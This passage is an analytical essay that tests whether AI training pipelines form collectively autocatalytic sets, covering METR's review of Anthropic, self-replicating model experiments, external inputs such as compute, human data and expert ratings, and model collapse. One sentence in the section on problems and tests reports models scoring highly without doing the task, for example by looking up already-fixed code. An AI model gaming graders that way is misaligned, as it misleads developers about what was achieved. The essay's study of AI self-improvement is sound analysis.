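Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

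Readers cannot check most of the evidence for these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclosed where they depended on redacted material. It also cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain.

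## Does the pipeline meet the definition of a collectively autocatalytic set?

The answer depends mostly on whether we count the people who work on the pipeline as part of the food set. If we do, the pipeline passes the RAF test, but so does a laboratory that trains models without AI help. If we leave people out, some small self-training loops still pass, but the process behind a leading commercial model appears to fail, based on public evidence.

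To apply the test outside chemistry, we must decide what counts as a reaction and what counts as a catalyst. For an economy, Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012) suggested in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* that the reactions are processes that turn raw materials into products. The catalysts are hammers, conveyor belts and factory machines, which other processes in the same economy have made. In AI development, the reactions would be writing data, selecting data, writing code and training, and the obvious candidate for a catalyst is an existing model.

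### A worked network

The following network is an illustration and leaves out most of what a real developer does. Its food set contains human text and problems (T), computing (K) and research aims (P). The model (M) catalyses all four reactions.

| Reaction | Inputs | Output | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing data | T + K | Synthetic data (S) | M |
| Selecting data | S + K | Selected data (D) | M |
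| Writing code | P + K | Training code (C) | M |
| Training | D + C + K | Model (M) | M |

(Here S and C no longer stand for the stoichiometric matrix and the set of catalysis assignments.) The network also represents every generation of the model as the same type, M, which is a large simplification if we want to know whether models improve.

The RAF algorithm first computes the closure of the food set, ignoring catalysts. T, K and P yield synthetic data and training code. Selection turns the synthetic data into selected data, and training turns the selected data and the code into a model. The closure therefore contains all seven items. Every reaction has its inputs and its catalyst in the closure, so the algorithm deletes no reactions, and the four reactions form a RAF set.

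The pipeline's reactions do not form a CAF set. Hordijk gives a version of the algorithm for CAF sets that adds a reaction only when its inputs and at least one of its catalysts are already present. It stops immediately on this network because every reaction needs M and M is not food, so someone has to produce the first model without using a model.

This also means that the network contains real feedback, since Golnik and colleagues proved that every RAF set that is not a CAF set contains a loop whose members can all increase together. To check this, suppose that writing data runs three times, selecting data and writing code run twice each, and training runs once. Writing data makes three batches of synthetic data and selection uses two of them, which leaves one. The network also gains one batch of selected data, one piece of training code and one model.

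All four reactions in the network are necessary. If we delete the code-writing reaction, there is no training code, so no model is trained and the two data reactions lose their catalyst. Deleting any of the other three has the same result. The four reactions are therefore an irreducible RAF.

### Where people belong

Listing research aims as food hides the people who choose them. Suppose instead that aims come from a fifth reaction, in which people (H) study existing work and decide what to try next:

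T → P, with catalyst H

Suppose also that people are not in the food set. No reaction in the network produces them, so they are not in the closure of the food set either. In its first pass, the algorithm deletes the new reaction because it has no catalyst. Without P, the remaining reactions cannot produce training code, and without code they cannot produce a model. The closure of the food set shrinks to T, K, S and D. In the second pass, the two data reactions still have their inputs but have lost their catalyst, while writing code and training lack both an input and a catalyst. The algorithm deletes all four, so the network contains no RAF set, even though models do every step except the one that only people can do.

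Adding people to the food set reverses the result. The aims reaction then has its input and its catalyst, P is again in the closure of the food set, and all five reactions remain. The aims reaction could run from food alone, but the other four still can't run until there is a model. The full set is therefore not a CAF set, and by the theorem it still contains feedback.

If people are food and catalyse every reaction, while models catalyse nothing, all five reactions survive again. In this case, people choose the aims, write the training examples (so S is no longer synthetic), select the good ones, write the code and run the training. The reactions can run in that order from food alone, so this is also a CAF set. A laboratory that has never used AI in its work therefore meets the formal definition of a collectively autocatalytic set.

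This laboratory is a production line, because the model comes out at the end and contributes to none of the earlier steps. The stoichiometric definition excludes it by requiring a loop with a net gain. However, this stricter definition excludes only laboratories with no feedback at all. If people can do every step and models speed up one of them by 1%, the network has a loop through that step and can qualify, although it would run almost as well without the loop.

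A more informative test is to remove people from the food set and see which reactions can still occur. This shows whether models could keep the process going, not just whether they take part in it.

Hordijk and Kauffman (2022) provide a precedent for restricting what food may catalyse. In *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, they simulated an economy that starts with ten goods, the food set, and creates new ones by combining those that exist. When the starting goods could act as catalysts, the networks often contained trivial RAF sets, in which a single process turned one starting good into something new, with another starting good as its catalyst. A search for irreducible RAFs always found these one-step sets. Hordijk and Kauffman therefore ran a simulation in which the starting goods could not be catalysts. The irreducible RAFs they sampled from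 it contained about 360 to 470 of the 1,101 production processes in the maxRAF.

A rule that no food can act as a catalyst would be too strict for AI. A code executor that checks programs is a fixed tool, much like the metal ions that living cells take from their surroundings, and there is little reason to exclude it. There is more reason to exclude people, because the question is whether AI systems can do the work that people now do, and a food set that includes people already includes the ability to do all that work.

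Requiring an AI pipeline to make everything it depends on would hold it to a standard that no living thing meets. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that every known organism depends on materials, energy and surroundings that it did not make, and that a virus borrows its host's entire machinery for replication. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the "self" in its title does not rule out outside components such as teacher models and verifiers. Both points are fair, and the definition includes a food set to allow for such outside inputs. People can also be counted as part of the food set when the subject is a company, because a company hires its staff and does not manufacture them. However, a positive result would then apply to the company and would show very little about its models.

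### How well the chemical terms fit

A model is an excellent catalyst in one respect, because generating text does not change its weights. The same file can therefore produce any amount of data, and a developer can easily copy it.

The comparison is also weaker because a chemical catalyst changes how fast a reaction goes but not what it makes. Platinum, palladium and nickel can each turn ethene and hydrogen into the same product, ethane. Two language models that start from the same text and computing will write different data, and one set may be much more useful than the other. The RAF test ignores such differences, so they don't change the verdict, but calling a model a "catalyst" understates what it contributes.

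Training data are unusual reactants because training does not use them up, so the same human text can train any number of models. In chemistry, something present in equal amounts before and after a reaction would normally count as a catalyst. But Golnik and colleagues mention that water can appear on both sides of an acid-base reaction as the solvent, and chemists need not regard it as a catalyst. The equation alone therefore doesn't always determine an item's role, and whoever builds the network has to decide.

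Whether we class an item as a reactant or a catalyst can change the result. If we called selected data and training code catalysts, the only input to training would be computing. The closure of the food set ignores catalysts, so it would then contain models trained without data or code. A sensible rule is to call an item a catalyst if the step could happen without it, even if only slowly, and a reactant otherwise. Training cannot happen without data, so data are a reactant. People can write training code without a model, so the model is a catalyst for that step. Computing is also a reactant, and a more ordinary one, because a chip-hour used for one training run is not available for another.

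The rule gives a less convenient answer when training starts from an existing model. If a developer trains a model from random weights, no earlier model is an input. But Self-Rewarding Language Models and Absolute Zero both adjust the weights of an existing model, so that model is an input to its successor. If we make M an input to the training reaction in the worked network, M is no longer in the closure of the food set, because the only reaction that makes a model already needs one. All four reactions then lose their catalyst, and the algorithm deletes them.

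*Self-sustaining autocatalytic networks within open-ended reaction systems* (Steel, 2015) calls a network of this kind a pseudo-RAF. It could keep going once it existed, but it could never form from its food set. To repair our network, we must either add a pretraining reaction that makes a model from human text or put a pretrained model in the food set. A loop that only fine-tunes its own weights therefore depends on a process outside it.

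The biggest mismatch is in how the network starts. Steel argues that the definition of a CAF set is too conservative, and that a RAF set is the better minimum for a self-sustaining network, because a reaction can first happen slowly without a catalyst. Training does not happen at all unless someone starts the run, even when the data, code and chips are in place.

In the history of AI, human work played the role of the slow reaction. Chen and colleagues recount Anthropic's timeline, in which people wrote all the code before 2023, then had help from chatbots, and later handed work to coding agents, some of which now delegate to other agents. The first models came from slow human work, and earlier models then helped make later ones.

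Human work resembles an uncatalysed reaction only if the network can eventually do without it. In a vessel of chemicals, a slow uncatalysed reaction may produce the first few molecules of a catalyst, but it hardly matters once they exist. If people have to step in during every development cycle, they are acting as a catalyst. We should therefore allow any amount of human work in producing the first model but none in later cycles.

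Two shortcuts would defeat the purpose of the test. The first is to treat a step done only by people as uncatalysed, which the widened definition by Huson and colleagues permits for reactions that are fast enough on their own. This has the same effect on the verdict as putting people in the food set. The second is to put the first model in the food set. The worked network would then become a CAF set, but the environment supplies food continually, whereas a first model arrives once. With M as food, the algorithm would keep the reactions that write data, select data and write code even if nobody ever trained another model.

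### Evidence for each catalytic link

We assumed that M catalyses every reaction in the worked network. A September 2026 result shows how much that assumption matters. In *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, Golnik and colleagues note that whether a set is food-generated depends only on the food and the reactions, not on the catalysts. They then prove that for any food-generated set of reactions, infinitely many catalyst assignments make it a RAF set.

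The proof takes only a few lines. Every reaction in a food-generated set already has its reactants, so the only thing it can lack is a catalyst. Give each reaction at least one catalyst from the closure of the food set, and the whole set passes. (There are infinitely many ways to do this because the assignments in the lemma include quantities, which can take any positive value.)

We can see how weak a requirement this is by counting the possible assignments in the worked network, leaving out quantities. It has seven items, all of them in the closure of the food set. The possible catalysts of a reaction can be any subset of those seven, which gives 2⁷ = 128 choices. Only the empty subset makes the reaction fail. For four reactions, the share of assignments under which the whole network is a RAF set is

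(127/128)⁴ ≈ 0.97.

If we chose the catalysts by tossing a coin for each pair of item and reaction, the network would meet the definition about 97% of the time. It would also do so if we declared that human text catalyses every reaction, but we would learn nothing about AI from that.

The same caution applies to the simulated economy of Hordijk and Kauffman. Every new good in it comes from goods that already exist, so the network is food-generated by construction, and only a shortage of catalysts could prevent a RAF set. With catalysts assigned at random, about half of the runs produced a RAF set when each good catalysed 5.5 production processes on average, and almost all did at a somewhat higher level. These results support the claim that an economy will contain an autocatalytic set if its goods catalyse enough of its processes. Hordijk and Kauffman go further and conclude that the results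 strongly support the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set, but that would require studying real production to find out whether real goods catalyse enough processes.

Chemists can test a proposed link directly, as Ashkenasy and colleagues did with their peptides. For an AI pipeline, we need evidence that each step goes faster, or becomes possible, with a model's help, and that it still works without people. Most published figures on AI's share of the work provide only the first kind of evidence.

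Huson and colleagues introduced catalyst sets for molecules that work only in combination. The same notation can distinguish steps a model can do alone from steps that also need a person. If a model, M, can do a step alone, {M} is a catalyst set for that step. If it needs a person, H, to direct or check it, the catalyst set is {M, H}, and the step fails without that person. A figure such as "AI wrote 80% of the code" is compatible with either case.

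### Today's pipeline without human catalysts

The table gives a rough reading of the public evidence for each step at the leading companies.

| Step | Who can do it on current evidence |
|---|---|
| Writing data | A model alone |
| Selecting data | A model or program alone, where answers are easy to check |
| Writing code | A model with people who direct and review it |
| Training | Mostly a model with people |
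| Setting aims | People, with some help from models |

The evidence is strongest for the two data steps. A model can write millions of training examples without anyone overseeing each one, and in mathematics and programming, software can select which to keep. For tasks such as giving advice, selection depends on a model's judgement, which is biased, so the step still runs without people but possibly less well.

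Writing code is harder to classify. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but people direct much of that work and review the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company calls the resulting bottleneck in human review a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the next slowest part limits it. Review can be a bottleneck only if the company waits for it, so in practice the catalyst set is {M, H}.

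Anthropic could in principle stop waiting for human review, and the code would still get written. Whether it would be good enough to train a leading model is unknown. The company's automated reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind earlier incidents, which suggests that dropping human review now would let similar bugs through. The RAF test can't represent this partial dependence, because it counts a step as either catalysed or not.

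Models have become much better at carrying out research that someone else has specified. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly saturated the benchmark. This is good evidence that a model can run an experiment, but the benchmark supplies the question, the method and the right answer, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose which experiment to run.

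A-Evolve-Training is the best evidence that a model can manage training alone, but it covered only post-training, and people chose its objective. METR's outside assessment found that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to producing Anthropic's leading models.

People still set most of the aims. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that people "still set our research priorities", choose which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions affect more than the first step, because the choice to scale up a system is part of training it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would go beyond the well-defined tasks that its systems now do under human direction.

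If we enter these links into the worked network and remove people, the algorithm's first pass deletes the steps for writing code, training and setting aims. Nothing then produces a model, so the algorithm also deletes the two data steps. Without people, the full pipeline therefore contains no RAF set. The result would be the same if models could write all the code and run all the training alone but setting aims still required a person.

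A reasonable objection to that last point is that an aim, like training data, is not used up, so people could set one and leave. An aim such as "raise the score on this benchmark" can guide many rounds of work, as the objective of A-Evolve-Training did for several weeks. Over such a period, it is fair to list aims as food. Doing so is less plausible for a series of leading models developed over years, because researchers keep learning which questions are worth asking. The longer the loop has to run, therefore, the more it depends on people.

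The model that comes out must also be able to help make the next one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the Claude agents catalysed the work but came from outside the network, and the small models they trained did not go on to do research or catalyse anything else. Removing people from such a project would automate it without making it collectively autocatalytic. AlphaEvolve comes closer to a loop, because it used Gemini models to speed up Gemini's own training.

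Absolute Zero has a loop that runs each cycle without people. The loop passes the test with people excluded, but only if the food set contains the pretrained model, the training code, the executor and the three kinds of puzzle. People did much of the work beforehand by producing these.

Hintze built a smaller loop that does more of the job itself, since each model produces the code that trains its successor, which starts from untrained weights. The loop passes on a "genome", a 1,791-character text that is also a program.

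1. A controlled software environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome. This produces a training program.
2. The box runs the training program, which builds a new language model with about 1.2 million weights and trains it to reproduce the genome.
3. The box gives the trained model a fixed prompt, "Let there be life!", and the model writes out a genome for the next generation.

Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and sampled 20 genomes from each model. In each sample, 14 or 15 genomes were exact copies. All the others contained errors that broke the program, but the exact copies were enough to keep the line going.

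This system fits the formal definition well. The food is the box and the computing it supplies. The model catalyses the writing of the genome, and the genome is both the model's training data and the program that trains it. Each needs the other, so the pair is a RAF set but not a CAF set, and something outside the loop had to write the first genome. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it, and Hintze prompted the model and reviewed the code. After that, people only have to leave the box running within each cycle. Five of the nine leading models that Hintze tested also wrote working genomes whose offspring could reproduce.

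These tiny models can only repeat their genome, so Hintze also tried the method on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained model with 0.6 billion weights that has knowledge of language and facts. After fine-tuning, this model could emit a genome, which trained a child on text sampled from the parent. The child learned to copy the genome almost perfectly. But when trained on two billion tokens (words or parts of words), it scored only about a third as far above chance as its parent on standard benchmarks. Making one such child takes about two days on a high-end Nvidia chip. Another child, trained on less text, emitted a genome that trained a grandchild.

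Hintze had to supply the Qwen model's genome because the model is too small to write one. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the Qwen model. No model that Hintze could afford to rebuild in this way can write the code for its own replication.

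## What does the loop take from outside?

The network in the worked example had only three outside inputs: human text and problems, computing, and research aims. A real developer needs many more, and how each one reaches the loop affects how long the loop could continue if its supply stopped.

| Input | What happens to it | Can models supply it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and chip time | Each training run uses it up | No, but they can reduce the amount needed |
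| Human text | It is still there after training | They can write substitutes |
| Problems, tests, expert ratings, research aims | Many lose their value as models improve | Mainly where software can check the answers |
| Chips, repairs, money, legal permission | They keep the developer going between runs | Sales of models bring in money, but little else |

A loop can more easily help people produce an input than make it without them. To test whether the loop can make an input without people, we can remove it from the food set, add the processes that produce it, and run the RAF algorithm again with people excluded. If the algorithm keeps those processes, the loop can make the input itself.

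### Electricity and chip time

Amazon runs the largest AI data centre now operating, at New Carlisle, for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that it can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers. The whole city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The next largest are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, with 824. The largest planned site, a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

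Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They describe the maximum power a site can draw, excluding cooling. A site may serve customers or run many smaller jobs, so its capacity is an upper limit on what one training run could use there.

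According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times what it spent in the same months of 2025. That spending covers answering customers' requests as well as training.

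Models already help run data centres. AlphaEvolve, for example, improved job scheduling in Google's. Such work gets more training out of the same chips and electricity, but it doesn't produce either. Fifty successive savings of 1%, the amount AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time, would still leave about three-fifths of the original need. The RAF test ignores amounts, so a loop that needs very little computing still fails the test if it has none.

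In Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace of progress depends entirely on how much computing is available and how efficiently the systems learn to use it. Computing would therefore remain part of the food set even if people no longer did any of the research.

### Human text

Training leaves a text unchanged, so a developer can use the same texts for every model. An enormous number of people wrote these texts. *What happens when AI trains itself?* (Prospect, 2023) reports how much one blog, the writer's own, contributed to a large collection of web pages used for training. The blog held twenty years of writing, ranked 42,458th among millions of sites and made up 0.0003% of the text.

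The essay also cites a forecast by Epoch that developers would almost certainly have trained on the whole stock of high-quality text before 2027. The next model could still learn from that text, but developers could no longer improve a model by adding more text of the same quality. The forecast covered books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. It is a poor guide to when progress might stall, because developers have since turned to other kinds of training material, such as practice tasks that a computer can score.

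Training removes nothing from the existing stock of human writing, but as more of the web comes from AI models, developers find it harder to collect recent writing that is certainly human. *Prospect* compares human writing to an aquifer that filled over thousands of years and that farmers are now pumping dry. This comparison is misleading about the existing stock but works better for new text.

### Human data inside the weights

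A training run can depend on human text that isn't listed among its inputs. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes "zero-data" training as starting from nothing but a base model. But a base model has already been pretrained on human text, and its weights carry what it learned into every later round.

The food set can hide this dependence or reveal it. Suppose a loop trains only on puzzles that it sets for itself:

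M₀ + D + K → M₁

Here M₀ is the base model, D the puzzles and their checked solutions, K the computing and M₁ the improved model. If we list M₀ as food, we can remove human text (T) from the food list and the algorithm still deletes nothing. To include the loop's history, we can take M₀ off the food list and add the pretraining run that made it. That run needs T, so removing T now also removes M₀, the puzzles and M₁.

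A loop that starts again from untrained weights still depends on human text. In Hintze's larger experiment, the child model wasn't trained on the human text used to train its Qwen parent, but any language ability it had came indirectly from that text.

At the leading companies, one base model may last through several product generations. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. If so, much of the knowledge in all those models came from one pretraining run, and the differences between them come largely from later training.

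For the same reason, the share of synthetic data in a training recipe is a poor measure of how much a model depends on people. At best, it shows who wrote the final version of the data. If a model learns only from text that another model wrote, the share is 100%, but that other model may have learned everything from human text. The reported share can also be too low, because data sold as human may come from a model. One researcher told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, that it is hard to make sure paid contractors are "not just using LLMs". In China, 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) relays reports that some suppliers sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement.

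None of this proves that a loop needs new human data in every round. The test allows any amount of human work in making the first model, including the text used to train M₀. Whether later rounds need more human data depends on how much is lost when models learn from one another.

### Problems, tests and ratings

Work such as a financial analysis or an advertisement has no automatic test like the ones for code. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article about the people who train AI, reports that companies have instead paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down, in detail, what counts as good work in their field. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a list of the qualities that made it ideal. Each task took hours.

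Mercor, the company that ran the project, has about 30,000 professionals working through it each week. One of them is Alice Chiao, a doctor who taught emergency medicine at Stanford. Gold (2026) reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that Chiao draws on real cases from her career and steps in when a model's answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade answers against criteria they worked out with others in their field. An analyst at PitchBook, which collects financial data, values this industry at $17 billion or more.

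Mercor's accounts suggest that AI developers are buying more human judgement as their models improve. The Information, a technology news site, saw documents showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Sacra estimates that annualized sales had reached $3 billion by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Mercor may have taken some of that business from rival suppliers, in which case its growth overstates the market's.

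Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise. An environment might consist of a copy of a spreadsheet program, tasks such as building a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares each result with a correct one. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000.

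These sums are small next to the cost of computing. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The two companies differ in size, so the comparison is rough. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. A faulty task wastes that computing, so developers have good reason to pay for careful work.

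Unlike a library of text, tasks wear out. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and makes the more successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.02 and n = 64, this comes to about 0.73, so even a task the model nearly always fails can be worth keeping. As the model improves, p rises, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of harder tasks. Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* reports that experts in some fields now struggle to find questions the models can't answer.

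Models can produce some of what the loop needs themselves, as Absolute Zero does with its programming puzzles. A model can also grade thousands of answers against criteria that an expert wrote once, and successful attempts in an environment can become training examples for another model. Some researchers expect environments to replace human ratings for certain kinds of work. But people still design most of the tasks and graders, so their work shifts from judging answers to building the tests.

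AI-built environments have a poor reputation. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "everyone" has AI write copies of websites without checking the code properly, and that the results are buggy and useless. Models also find ways to get a high score without doing the task, such as by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. A grader may need many rounds of correction before it stops rewarding such tricks. Interviewees said the main obstacle to producing more tasks was quality control, including the need for managers to oversee it.

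Human-made tests have faults too. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. It had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate across the whole test is probably lower, but a model could still do the work correctly and get a low score. OpenAI has stopped using the test.

Developers in China buy the same kind of material. 硅星人 reports that a record of how a person used an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a record of a complete piece of work for about 10,000 yuan. When the founder of a profitable software company asked a friend at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, for advice about technology, the friend suggested selling data instead of products. Buyers now train models with and without a batch of data to see whether it helps, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was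 a mess. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest AI laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

Research aims, which people still mostly set, are the part of this human supply with the least prospect of an automatic check.

### Chips, money and permission

Chips last for many training runs, but somebody has to manufacture, install, repair and eventually replace them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported in May that they would probably spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Models contribute to chip design. For example, AlphaEvolve simplified circuits in Google's AI chips. But a design still needs a factory to turn it into a chip, a construction crew to build the data centre and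 a utility to connect it to the grid. Anthropic lists chip production and grid expansion among the things that could hold back AI progress, however capable the models become. It also predicts that robotics will improve soon after AI research becomes fully automatic.

Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, but the company buys computing from outside. The same IPO prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. At least $110 billion of this will go to Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI by 2029, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. SpaceXAI develops competing models, so Anthropic depends on a rival for part of its computing.

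Money is the outside input that models have come closest to replacing. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, more than half of it on research and development, and took in about $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Investors had to cover much of the difference. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, they cost 55% of its revenue ($8.95 billion of $16.3 billion), according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

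There is now a second loop, in which models earn money, the money pays for computing, and the computing trains and runs models. We could add it to the worked network as two more reactions, one that turns customers' money into revenue with the model as its catalyst, and one that turns revenue into chip time. Customers, suppliers and the people who negotiate the contracts remain outside the loop. The loop is also sensitive to prices. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72, which the company attributed to expensive short-term computing.

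Anthropic's current revenue is also far too small to cover what it has promised to buy. It took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and about half of its $900.9 billion in purchase commitments falls due by the end of 2030. Unless sales keep growing quickly, investors will have to pay for much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. In his reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors. If he is right, people who buy the shares are partly paying for an attempt to make the loop less dependent on people.

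A developer also needs permission to use what it trains on. By 2023, authors had begun to sue over the use of their books, and American law allows fines of up to $150,000 for each infringement. Anthropic's prospectus still lists copyright disputes as a risk. AI companies can also refuse each other permission. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint thinks these probably include other AI laboratories that train on Claude's answers. Claude is an outside input to such a laboratory, and Anthropic can cut off access.

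### Do so many inputs rule out autocatalysis?

*Prospect* compares AI systems to nineteenth-century power looms. A loom wove cloth faster than hundreds of weavers, but it needed many workers to load the thread, mend breaks and maintain the machine. By the same reasoning, we might say that a process that needs power stations, chip factories, doctors and investors can't be making itself.

A process is autocatalytic if its product helps to make the next one, no matter how many other things the process needs. AI training meets this test because a model helps to build the next model. A loom would fail it even if it needed no workers, because cloth doesn't help to build looms.

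The formal definition allows any food set, and a larger one can never turn a pass into a fail. Suppose a set of reactions R′ is a RAF set with food set F, and we add more items to get a larger food set G. Everything that R′ can build from F it can also build from G, so

cl_R′(F) ⊆ cl_R′(G).

Every reaction had its reactants and a catalyst in the smaller closure, so it has them in the larger one too. Living things also vary in how much they take from outside. The bacterium *E. coli* can grow on glucose and a few mineral salts, while people have to get nine amino acids and most of their vitamins from food. People need more from outside, but we still regard human metabolism as self-sustaining.

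To judge how dependent a network is, it makes more sense to find the smallest food set with which it still passes, keeping the level of detail the same, than to count the items in its food set. The count depends on how finely we divide the inputs. "Computing" is one item in the worked network, but we could equally list every chip, cable and cooling pump. A longer list can even mean less dependence. If two suppliers sell interchangeable chip time and we list them separately, the network still passes if we remove either one. The worked network needs all three of its inputs. Without text there is no training data, without aims there is no training code, and without computing no reaction can run, so if we remove any one of them, the algorithm deletes everything.

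The objection keeps some force because the loop's inputs differ from the food in theories of the origin of life. There, the food consists of simple molecules that exist whether or not anything feeds on them. An AI developer's food includes chips designed for training models and tests written to improve them. People make these because AI companies pay for them, and would stop if the companies disappeared. Widening the boundary to include the factories and the test writers would reduce the food to things like ore, sunlight and water, but the network would then need millions of workers as catalysts. If that network were collectively autocatalytic, the self-producing set would be an industrial economy with AI as one part.

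## What happens when outside data and outside checks are withdrawn?

If each model trains only on unchecked output from the one before, the models get worse over the generations. Keeping the original data alongside the new data prevents most of the damage. An independent check on the outputs can make the models better, but only up to what the check can detect.

When we removed human text from the food set of the worked network, the RAF algorithm deleted every reaction, because the first model could not have formed without that text. But a developer who already has a model can withdraw the text and keep the loop running. The experiments in this section do that. They also test whether later models are as good as the first, which the RAF algorithm does not do.

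### How repeated copying loses information

Model collapse can happen without any language or neural network. Suppose we draw ten numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and fit a new bell curve to them. We then discard the numbers, draw ten more from the new curve, and fit again.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this average tends to come out too small. For a sample of N numbers,

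expected new variance = (1 − 1/N) × old variance.

After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/N)ᵗ:

| Rounds | 10 numbers per round | 100 numbers per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 |

Larger samples slow the shrinkage but don't stop it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the curve's spread disappears in roughly as many rounds as there are numbers in each sample.

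Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, which keeps the expected variance at 1. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain, so a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves 75%. The variance therefore shrinks in almost every run, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average at 1. With ten numbers per round, a typical run has about a tenth of its original variance left after 20 rounds.

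In text, rare words disappear first. Suppose a word appears once in a million words, and a model that has learned every word's frequency exactly writes another million. The word has about a 37% chance of being missing from the new text. A word that appeared five times has less than a 1% chance. Once a word is missing, later models can't recover it, because each learns only from the text of the one before. Suresh and colleagues found that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text.

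Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases "early model collapse". In late model collapse, the model's output hardly resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

They tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. At 34, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens at each step.) The model then received 64-token passages from the articles and wrote the next 64 tokens of each. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. The researchers trained the next model on this dataset, then repeated the process with each new model. They ran each experiment five times.

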